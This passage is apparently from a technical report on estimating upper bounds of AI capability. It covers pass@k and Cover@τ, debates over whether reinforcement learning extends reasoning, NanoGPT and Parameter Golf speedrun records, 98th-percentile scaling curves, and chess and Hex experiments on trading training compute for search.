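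Some models did much worse with a larger allowance. GPT-OSS-120B solved 91% of the programming tasks with a single answer, 97% with two attempts, and 69% with three attempts and a judge. On the app workflows, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 78 tasks, but only 55 when it had to review its work every two turns. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 12% to zero on those workflows when it had to compare plans, but a stage of the protocol failed in up to 159 of its 160 attempts. Its score therefore reflects its failure to follow the required format and is almost no evidence of whether comparing plans helps.

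### When revision lowers the score

Revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the initial answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of right answers that it loses. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,d$$

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, then revises its answers, correcting a fraction $r=0.3$ of the wrong ones and spoiling a fraction $d=0.1$ of the right ones. Revision adds $20\times0.3=6$ points and removes $80\times0.1=8$, so it lowers accuracy by 2 points even though the model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. With the same rates, a model starting at 50% would gain 10 points. The break-even accuracy is $r/(r+d)$, or 75% here. As a model gets better at a task, it must therefore spoil a smaller fraction of its right answers, for a given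 $r$, for revision to remain worthwhile.

Some gains and losses from revision come from missing answers rather than rewritten ones. DeepSeek's only loss from revision in programming happened because its critique was cut off and it then submitted nothing, although its first program was correct. One of its two gains in mathematics came from filling in an answer it had left empty on the first try. To measure whether a model can recognize its own mistakes, an evaluator has to separate these cases from real rewrites.

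### Right answers by luck

Coverage at large $k$ can be high just because a question has few plausible answers. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The base model reached 100% coverage with 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among the 30 values would reach 97% with 100 attempts. Having every possible answer among the attempts doesn't help someone without the answer key choose the right one.

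Their alternative measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. It is closely related to pass@k. If $G(\tau)$ is the Cover@τ curve, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

For large $k$, nearly all the weight falls on tiny values of τ, so pass@k mostly measures how many problems the model can solve at all, however rarely. On a harder version of the probability problems, the base model had the best pass@k at large $k$, but its Cover@τ dropped sharply once τ reached 2.5%.

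Luck matters less when a wrong solution is unlikely to pass the check. A program that passes a good set of hidden tests is probably correct, however many attempts it took, and anyone with those tests could have picked it out from the other attempts.

### Whether reinforcement learning moves the edge

The longest-running argument about coverage concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, by comparing trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but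 the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues concluded that a base model's abilities limit what it can do after reinforcement learning, and used the base model's pass@256 as a proxy for that limit. The trained model's single-attempt accuracy stayed more than 40 points below it with every reinforcement learning algorithm they tried. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised coverage above the base model's.

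Pass@256 is a flawed upper bound because the same model might solve more problems with 1,000 attempts, and there is no natural number of attempts at which to stop. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, note that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so enough attempts would produce any answer. The so-called edge of a model's ability is a success rate of roughly one in $k$, below which $k$ attempts will usually all fail. The useful question is whether training moves a problem's success rate across that threshold.

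One reply is that the base models sometimes guessed the right answer. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on two years of AIME. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

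Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read solutions themselves. They found at least one correct solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and for 5 of 6 problems from AIME 2024. These samples are small. Wen and colleagues covered many more solutions but relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to mark them. Luck probably inflates the base models' scores on AIME, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because the base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing rarely works.

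Gains and losses can also cancel out in total coverage. Wu and colleagues compared models question by question, with up to 8,192 attempts in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Both models solved 2,388. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, training in the same model family raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the base and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. All eight trained models in the comparison lost more questions than they gained, though some by very little.

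Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the losses may come from how developers run the training. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the success rate is probably around 1/8, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it does concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In their experiment, continuing from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

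When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that remained unsolved after eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of only three problems on a 30-problem contest. On three larger benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.4 points. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and a single training set. The results are better evidence that developers can avoid the losses than that this method adds much new ability.

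*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a compatible account, in which training helps on problems where the model's most common answer is correct and hurts on problems where a correct answer appears but a wrong one is more common. Majority voting also fails on the second group, so extra attempts with a good checker are most valuable there.

The token budget also affects the comparison. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with base models that already reasoned at length, a case Yue and colleagues had left open. At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, most of the change in single-attempt accuracy came from whether the models finished within the budget. On problems selected because the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, increasing the budget to 64,000 raised the base models' accuracy from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68% at 4,000.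 Where the base models had enough tokens from the start, the trained models did better mainly because more of their finished answers were right.

Shan Yang also measured how much of the gain came from problems that the base model had finished eight times, always with a wrong answer. Net of the reverse cases, these problems added at most 2.1 points on each of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang resampled the models or read the solutions. All these models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not apply to the much larger training runs of leading developers.

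Other experiments start with tasks on which the base model fails every attempt. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used a puzzle called Manufactoria, in which a program sorts robots by the colored patterns on their tapes. They invented the programming syntax, so no model could have seen it before. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model had 0% coverage with 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress either, because there were no successes to reward.

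Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it ended up solving all the test puzzles in that family. The base model had no successes in 128 attempts, so its coverage at that budget was not an upper bound on what reinforcement learning could reach, though its true success rate may not have been exactly zero.

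Partial credit doesn't always work. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that neither finer-grained rewards nor incentives for diversity got training started on a graph-search task, but adding easier examples did. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a smaller gain on mazes shown as images. The base model never solved the harder ones in 512 attempts, and training that included mazes with two turns brought success on those to about 10%.

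These results conflict less with those of Yue and colleagues than the two sides' headline claims suggest. Yue and colleagues limited their claim to current training methods, and the ordinary method did fail on Manufactoria. But it failed because of what the training rewarded, and the same model learned the task once the rewards changed. A base model's coverage can therefore help predict what ordinary reinforcement learning will achieve, but an evaluator who wants an upper bound must also rule out that better rewards or better-chosen training problems would achieve more.

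## The best score a given training budget can buy

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute must choose the model's design, its training data and the rule that updates its weights. These choices make up the training recipe, and the capability of a training budget is the best score that any permitted recipe could reach with it. Contests among many people using the same budget provide lower bounds on that score. Researchers have also used the scores of thousands of finished models to estimate the top of the score range statistically.

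### Two ways to run a contest

A competition organizer can set a target quality and reward the model that reaches it with the smallest training budget, or set the budget and reward the model with the best quality. Either way, each valid entry shows that the budget it used is enough to reach the quality it achieved.

The NanoGPT speedrun (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*) fixes the quality a language model must reach, and contestants try to reach it in the least training time. They train on eight Nvidia H100 chips until the model's loss on held-out web text is at most 3.28. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At 3.28, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens, since $e^{3.28}\approx 26.6$. Contestants may redesign the model and the training method, but may not alter the streams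 of training and validation tokens or use certain slow compiler settings.

Identical training runs end with slightly different losses, so a contestant must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average meets the target. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that ten test runs of one record-setting recipe had an average loss of 3.27865, with a standard deviation of 0.00105. That average is 0.00135 below the target of 3.28, a margin of four standard errors. A recipe whose true average was 3.28 would do that well only about once in 700 tries.

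AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, also measures how long training takes to reach a set quality. It fixes the model as well as the data, so any difference in time comes from the training algorithm.

Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in the spring of 2026, fixed the budget instead. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, contestants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a model, and the compressed weights and training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes. The score was the number of bits per byte the model used to encode unseen web text. The rules allowed models to split text into tokens differently, and counting per byte made their scores comparable.

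More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries to the contest. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte. A megabyte of new text would compress to about 153 kilobytes at the first rate and 132 at the second.

### How far the records fell

The NanoGPT speedrun has the longer history. The table combines Jordan's list of early records with later times from Brunborg (2026), *N-gram hinted language modeling*. The last row is Brunborg's own run.

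| Date | Time to reach the target | Total speedup | Change that brought this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 | Starting point, a reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8 | Muon, a new rule for updating weights |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | 9 | Faster attention code and longer stretches of text |
| January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | 15 | Smaller training batches |
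| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33 | A small correction to the attention layers |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 | Many changes at once, including lower-precision arithmetic |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 | Hints looked up in a table of training text |

A 2024 estimate that the target required roughly 45 minutes would have been at least 400 times too high. The other contests had shorter runs of records, but their early records also left much room for improvement. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest for models that make predictions from tables of data, in which the time to reach a set accuracy on one chip fell from 74 minutes to 55 seconds.

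Much of the early slack came from leaving out methods that people already knew. METR (2026) classified the 77 NanoGPT records set by March 2026, when the total speedup was 31-fold. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries multiplied the speed by 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented during the contest by 1.6. An expert in 2024 could therefore have guessed that the first record was far from the limit by listing the published methods it didn't use. That kind of guess gets harder as contestants use up the literature. Only one of the first 20 records came from an original invention, but a third of the later ones did.

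A plateau in a record is weak evidence that the record has reached a limit. The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

The May 2026 record is an even better example, because the people who set it, djdumpling and two classmates at Yale, had searched hard for improvements. They tried about two dozen approaches, and most made things worse. Several newer update rules rely on slow-moving averages that need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, longer than the whole run. Other changes sped up each step but forced the software to recompile, which took more time than the faster steps saved.

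The successful change removes part of each attention layer's output that repeats information the model already has. It adds 36 adjustable numbers, which control how much each part of the network removes. With this change, the model could reach the target in 30 fewer steps, saving about 0.6 seconds. Without it, cutting those 30 steps left the loss at 3.283, just above the target.

djdumpling concluded that the existing recipe was "a tight local optimum along nearly every direction we probed", while adding that these were directions the recipe had already explored. Within five months, other contestants had halved the time, and Brunborg had cut it to a twelfth.

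Brunborg's method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which earlier entries had left mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give each one. On some passages that appear only a few times in the training text, including one from *Moby-Dick*, the loss was between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the overall gain came from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

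This is a valid lower bound for the stated target, but the target measures only how well a model predicts web text. Two models with the same loss can have different abilities, and one that reaches it partly by looking up stock phrases may well be worse at other tasks.

### What the contest budget leaves out

The speedrun measures time on a particular machine, and a recipe can be faster without using fewer operations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI models to estimate the number of operations in successive NanoGPT records and found that most of the gain in time came from reducing that number. Brunborg's record probably fits that pattern less well, because it depends on processors that earlier runs barely used.

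The budget also excludes the cost of finding the recipe. Andrej Karpathy, whose GPT-2 reproduction was the speedrun's starting point, reported in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that training a model better than the largest GPT-2 took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. At that price, a ten-minute Parameter Golf run costs about $4. The company Runpod sponsored $1 million of computing for the contest, enough for about 250,000 such runs. Someone who already has the winning recipe can therefore reach a score of 1.058 in ten minutes, but a developer whose budget also had to cover the search would do much worse.

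AI agents also keep finding better recipes when they search longer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs in which AI agents worked alone on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps to 3,010 in a day and to 2,726 in just under nine days. The nine-day result closed 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record, a record that works out to about 2,600 steps.

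The best score in a contest depends on which training methods the rules allow. In January 2025, a contestant reached the NanoGPT target in 2.77 minutes, beating the official record at the time, by splitting the text into tokens differently. Jordan listed the run as notable but outside the rules. Parameter Golf allowed that change and also let models keep learning during the test from text they had already been scored on. Evaluation had a separate ten-minute limit, so some of the improvement in scores came from computation outside the training budget.

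An entry that breaks the rules gives no bound. OpenAI reports that when invalid entries got unusually good scores, other contestants' AI agents sometimes copied and built on them. The organizers reproduced every record on the main leaderboard themselves, so those scores are much more trustworthy than a typical entry's.

Some tricks for tiny models also work on large ones, which partly answers the other common objection, that they won't. When Jordan scaled up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the usual size, it matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier recipe. That 2.5-fold saving is smaller than the gain at the small size, where the same recipe was more than three times as fast as the baseline. Muon has been used at still larger scale, in the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. These results are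 decent evidence that particular methods carry over, but a 400-fold speedup on a small model gives no reason to expect a 400-fold saving on a large one.

### Fitting a curve to the top of the range

Contests exist for only a few training budgets, but thousands of models have public test scores. Scaling laws fitted to such data describe how performance improves with training compute. If the training recipe stays the same, a model's loss usually falls smoothly enough as compute increases to extrapolate. Benchmark scores are less regular because most developers train their models further after pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict a large body of text. As a result, two models with the same pretraining compute can have very different scores.

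In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin, Syrgkanis and Kakade deal with this spread by fitting a curve near the top of it. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of models and some 2,000 new ones, on six benchmarks. Each model is a point, with its score $y$ between 0 and 1 plotted against $z$, the base-10 logarithm of the operations spent on pretraining. The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that rises and then levels off:

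$$q(z)=y_0+\frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta z)}},\qquad \beta\ge 0$$

The score starts near $y_0$ for very small budgets and approaches $y_0+L$ for very large ones, while $a$ and $\beta$ set where it rises and how steeply. Under this formula, the curve can't fall as compute grows and must eventually level off. The leveling-off is therefore partly an assumption, so a fitted ceiling below 100% doesn't establish a limit on what compute can achieve.

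Ordinary curve fitting would put the line through the middle of the points. To put it near the top, the researchers use quantile regression, which replaces the usual squared error with the pinball loss. If a model's score differs from the curve by $r=y-q(z)$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(r)=\max\big(\tau r,\,(\tau-1)r\big)$$

with $\tau=0.98$. A model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the total, and a model one point below adds only 0.02, so the fit works 49 times as hard to avoid leaving models above the line.

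Suppose 100 models used the same compute, and three of them score above the line. Raising the line slightly reduces the loss by $3\times0.98=2.94$ per point for the models above it and increases it by $97\times0.02=1.94$ per point for the models below, so the fit improves. With only one model above the line, raising it would reduce the loss by 0.98 and increase it by 1.98 per point, so lowering the line improves the fit. The two effects balance when two models are above the line and 98 are below, so minimizing this loss finds the 98th percentile. Zhang and colleagues smooth the kink in the loss at $r=0$ to make the fitting easier.

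These estimates are for a pretraining budget of $10^{24}$ operations. That is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 20 trillion tokens, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 0.83 |
| BBH | A mixture of difficult reasoning tasks | 0.70 |
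| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.56 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a competition mathematics set | 0.54 |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 0.54 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.42 |

### Why not use the best score?

The best score at each budget depends on how many people have tried, which is a problem for fitting the curve to it, even though capability is defined as a maximum. Between January and March 2025, the leaderboard gained 197 models based on Llama-3-8B and 10 based on Llama-2-70B. If scores followed a bell curve in both groups, the best of 197 would be about 2.7 standard deviations above average and the best of 10 only about 1.5. In a curve fitted to the best scores, that difference would look like an effect of compute. The 98th percentile doesn't systematically rise with the number of models, though it is hard to estimate from only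 ten.

A single suspicious model can also determine the maximum. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B, whose name includes "Benchmaxx", scored 0.83 on BBH and 0.48 on MATH Level 5. The next-best scores among models with the same base were 0.36 and 0.08. Real improvements usually spread to other models, so an isolated score like this suggests that the developer trained on the test questions or something close to them. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

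A 98th-percentile curve can also be tested against later data. If the curve is right and conditions don't change, 98% of new models should score below it. A curve drawn through the highest scores can't be tested this way, because it doesn't imply that any particular share of new models will score below it.

The drawback is that about 2% of models are above the curve by design. If their scores are genuine, developers have already achieved more with the same training budget than the curve indicates. The curve is therefore closer to a smoothed lower bound on capability than to an upper one, even though it runs along the top of the data. It still helps a developer estimate what a competent team can expect. For an evaluator worried about the best that anyone could do, the models above the curve matter most, once someone has checked them for leaked test answers.

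### How well the curve predicted later models

The researchers grouped the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on models from the next. Coverage error is the share of those later models at or below the curve, minus the intended 98%. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the error stayed within 2 percentage points.

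Coverage alone can't show that the curves weren't too high. No more than 100% of models can be below a curve, so the error can never exceed $+2$ points, and a flat line at a perfect score would always pass. An error within 2 points therefore means only that at least 96% of later models stayed below the line. This is good evidence that the curves weren't too low for the next few months' models.

The pinball loss does penalize a curve for being too high, though only lightly. On that measure, the sigmoid's error on later models was 21% lower than a flat line's that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps predict the top scores. A more flexible rising curve did about equally well, so the simple S-shape doesn't seem to sacrifice much accuracy.

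A longer test used models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard. On most benchmarks, the best of these models still scored below the old curves. The main exceptions were on MATH Level 5, where the top scores had kept rising from one period to the next and the newer models raised them further, mostly at large compute budgets.

In a separate fit by model size, the estimated 98th percentile for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. Some of this gain comes from training on more text, which uses more compute. But training a 13-billion-parameter model reaches $10^{24}$ operations after only about 13 trillion tokens. The estimate of 0.54 for mathematics at that budget, which pools models from different periods, is therefore probably well below what newer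 recipes achieve.

Leaked test questions could also raise scores over time. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing 90 models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held in February 2025, with their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. If AIME questions had leaked into training data, models released after the contest should do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict. They did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference ($p=0.15$). Every model in the comparison came out after MATH-500, so the test can't rule out leaks from MATH, the benchmark on which the curve moved most.

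### Estimating the curve from fewer tests

Running thousands of models through six benchmarks is expensive, and many of the results are nearly redundant. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a way to choose which models to test based only on their pretraining compute and size. They assume the cost of testing a model is proportional to its number of parameters.

The method starts with a few models at the extremes of compute and near the steepest part of the curve, which give a rough first fit. It then estimates how uncertain the curve would be at each level of compute if a given set of models were tested. For a set $S$, the approximate variance at level $b$ is

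$$v_b(S)\approx j_b^{\top}\Big(\eta I+\sum_{i\in S}j_i\,j_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}j_b$$

Here $j_i$ is a list of four numbers, each giving how much the curve at model $i$'s compute would move if one of the curve's four parameters changed slightly. $j_b$ is the same list for level $b$, and $\eta I$ is a tiny term that keeps the calculation stable. A model helps most when it reduces uncertainty about a combination of parameters that the other models leave uncertain. The method repeatedly adds the model that reduces the average variance most for its cost, until the money runs out. It gives a bonus to levels of compute that have few tested models.

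Curves fitted using about 20% of the full testing budget predicted later models nearly as well as curves fitted to all the data. On GPQA and MuSR, 5% was enough. Evaluators can therefore keep the curve up to date with much less testing, but the selection ignores how each model was trained. An evaluator looking for the first sign that a new training recipe beats the curve should also test models with unusual recipes, even if their compute and size add little to the fit.

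### What can push scores above the curve

A new kind of recipe could beat the fitted curve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would detect this only when too many new models appeared above the curve.

The speedrun shows how abruptly that can happen. None of the dozens of NanoGPT records from January 2025 until the time reached 67.56 seconds cut the previous time by more than 8.1%. The next record cut the time by 41%, and Brunborg's run cut the remaining time by 83%. A curve fitted to the earlier records would have accurately described years of steady work but missed both jumps.

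Compute that the horizontal axis leaves out can also raise scores. The axis counts only the base model's pretraining, not later training or the compute used to train any larger model whose answers served as training data. These omissions can be very large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's published figures for pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all the company's progress in that period to later training and the move to reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues found that, among leading commercial models with known compute, scores on the hardest GPQA questions rose with pretraining compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 showed no such pattern.

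The test protocol is also fixed, since all the new evaluations followed the leaderboard's procedure. A better scaffold or more inference compute could therefore raise scores above the curve without any change in training. Developers can also choose to use less compute for training and more for inference.

Extrapolating to larger budgets is even riskier. When the researchers tested a curve on the next period's models, they used only the range of compute that both periods covered. The tests therefore don't show how accurately a curve predicts results for training runs larger than any in the data, where the prediction depends on the assumed S-shape.

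## Games with known best play, and trading training compute for inference compute

The S-shaped curve in the previous section levels off partly because its formula requires it to. In some games, computers have worked out the best move in every position, so the highest possible score is known exactly. For example, programs have calculated the outcome of every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and stored the results in files called tablebases. An evaluator can use these to check whether an engine's move was a mistake, without relying on a judge.

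Perfect play is the ceiling of the task, but the best that any program could do with a limited budget may be lower. Let $A$ be the share of positions an engine plays correctly, and $A^*(B)$ the best share any program could reach with budget $B$. Then

$$1-A=\big(1-A^*(B)\big)+\big(A^*(B)-A\big)$$

The tablebase gives the left side, $1-A$, exactly. On the right, $1-A^*(B)$ is the loss that no program could avoid within the budget, and $A^*(B)-A$ is the loss that a better program would avoid. The tablebase doesn't show how the total divides between these two terms, unless the engine makes no mistakes, in which case both are zero. The theory of bounded optimality compares an agent with $A^*(B)$ rather than with perfect play.

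The budget also has to limit memory. A program that stored the whole tablebase could play these endings perfectly with almost no computation, so a limit on search alone would still allow perfect play.

### Counting mistakes in chess endings

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine whose neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested the engine on nine endings with three or four pieces, using every position in which a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that only delayed a win was still correct.

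They compared an early network, saved after 60 training updates, with a much stronger later one. Each played without search and with a search of 400 simulations, which are the steps that extend the search tree. The table shows the number of mistakes in four of the endings.

| Ending | Positions | Early network, no search | Early network, 400 simulations | Later network, no search | Later network, 400 simulations |
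|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |

In queen-against-rook endings, adding a search of 400 simulations to the early network helped slightly more than all the later training did. In rook-against-rook endings, the early network with search made 24 times as many mistakes as the later network without it. How well search replaces training therefore varies even between endings of the same game. The later network with search made no mistakes in rook-against-rook endings, so the lower bound on its capability equals the upper bound on those positions.

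Larger searches usually removed more mistakes. In winning positions with pawn against pawn, the later network made 4,390 mistakes per million positions without search, 102 with 400 simulations, 33 with 800 and 15 with 1,600.

A small search can also replace a correct move with a wrong one. In one position, the network alone chose a winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations led the engine to choose a king move that only draws, because the network overrated the resulting position. The engine chose the winning move after about 2,700 simulations. In another position, it needed about 12,000. An evaluator who tested those two positions with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations would have seen only failures.

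Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, added a sample of five-piece endings and a second engine, Stockfish. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made them in 1.32% and 1.07%. Stockfish's small network is built for speed inside a search, so this test doesn't suit it. The researchers also set its rating to 2850, which normally weakens the engine's play, so that setting may have caused some of its mistakes.

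### Whole games of chess without search

No tablebase covers chess from the opening position, so researchers compare engines by Elo rating. Ratings show which engine is stronger but not how far either is from perfect play.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's strength they could train into a network that doesn't search. They had Stockfish evaluate 15.3 billion moves, which would take 8,864 days if done one after another, and trained networks to predict the evaluations. To choose a move, a trained network evaluates each legal move once and plays the one it rates highest.

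The largest network, with 270 million parameters, had a tournament rating of 2299. The version of Stockfish that supplied its training data, which spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, was rated 2711. Search also greatly improved other engines' ratings. Leela rose from 2292 with its move-proposing network alone to 2858 with 400 simulations, and AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that inspired Leela, rose from 1777 to 2470.

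Stockfish's rating rose from 2711 to 2935 when it had 1.5 seconds to divide freely among the legal moves, instead of 50 milliseconds for each one. The total time is about the same in a position with 30 legal moves, so the 2711 rating was a loose lower bound on what Stockfish could do in 1.5 seconds.

Networks without search have since become much more efficient. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested a new network design with the 2024 network as a reference:

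| Network | Rating | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 network, evaluating every legal move | 2299 | 427 billion |
| Chessformer, choosing a move in one pass | 2374 | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, evaluating every legal move | 2466 | 152 billion |

The new network played at least as well as the old one using a fifty-sixth of the computation. Within about two years, results had shown that the 2024 rating was not the limit of play without search.

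Ratings from different groups of opponents shouldn't be plotted on the same curve. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, report that the 2024 network was rated 2895 in online games against people but 2299 against engines. Puzzle scores can't replace ratings either. In the same study, a network trained on puzzles alone made the largest puzzle gains but lost about 260 rating points.

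Even without a tablebase, an evaluator can prove that an engine has made some errors. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a way to search for contradictions, such as a large change in the engine's evaluation after it plays its own recommended move. The two evaluations can't both be right, so each contradiction reveals at least one error. Increasing Leela's search eightfold, to 3,200 nodes (positions in the search tree), reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

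### The Hex experiments

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Computers have solved it on small boards. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones used Hex to measure how training and search affect playing strength. Jones trained AlphaZero agents, which learn only by playing against themselves, varying the sizes of the networks and boards.

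Jones measured compute in arithmetic operations. The compute for a move is the number of search nodes multiplied by the number of operations per node. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives a figure of about 4.12 million operations per node for one of the networks, so a search of 64 nodes, the number used in training, takes about 264 million operations.

Perfect play has a rating of zero on this scale. The first player in Hex can force a win, so two perfect players who took turns going first would each win half their games. An agent rated −500 would win about 5% of its games against a perfect player.

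Ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the rate was the same for every board size. With compute fixed, strength fell predictably as the board grew, so experiments on small boards, which need less compute, could predict results on larger ones. Jones also found that agents could train less and keep the same strength if they searched more.

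Later researchers measured that exchange in more detail. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the experiments and fitted

$$\text{Elo}=E+\sigma_1(\log C)+\sigma_2(\log M)$$

where $C$ is training compute, $M$ is the number of search nodes, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are S-shaped curves. Suppose that, at some level of strength, ten times as much training adds $a$ rating points and ten times as much search adds $b$. An agent with a tenth of the training then needs about $10^{a/b}$ times as much search to play equally well.

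For weak agents, $a/b$ was about 1.6, so cutting training by a factor of 10 required about 40 times as much search. For strong agents, 13 times as much search replaced 40 times as much training, or about 5 times as much search for each factor of 10 in training. Above a rating of about −500, further improvement required more search, not just larger networks. At perfect play, reducing either training or search made the agent worse, so one could no longer be traded for the other.

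*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. If the same law held for Go and chess, DeepMind could have built stronger programs in the same training time by using networks up to 100 times larger. However, nobody has shown that it holds for those games, and it may not, because they have far more positions and possible moves.

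### The exchange rate for language models

For language models, the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute matters to policy as well as to measurement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Such a ban would be less effective if developers could make up for less training by using more inference compute.

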